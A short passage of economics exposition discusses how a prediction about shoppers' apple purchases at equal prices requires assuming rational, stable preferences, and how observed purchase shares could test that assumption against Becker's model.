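The first reading's prediction for equal prices therefore requires people to have fixed rankings as well as budgets. The assumption of rationality is needed here, although *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* found it superfluous in Becker's model. The prediction also gives economists a new way to test that assumption. If 70% of shoppers buy more than four apples at the new prices, no rational population with stable tastes can account for all three sets of shares, even though one could account for the first two.
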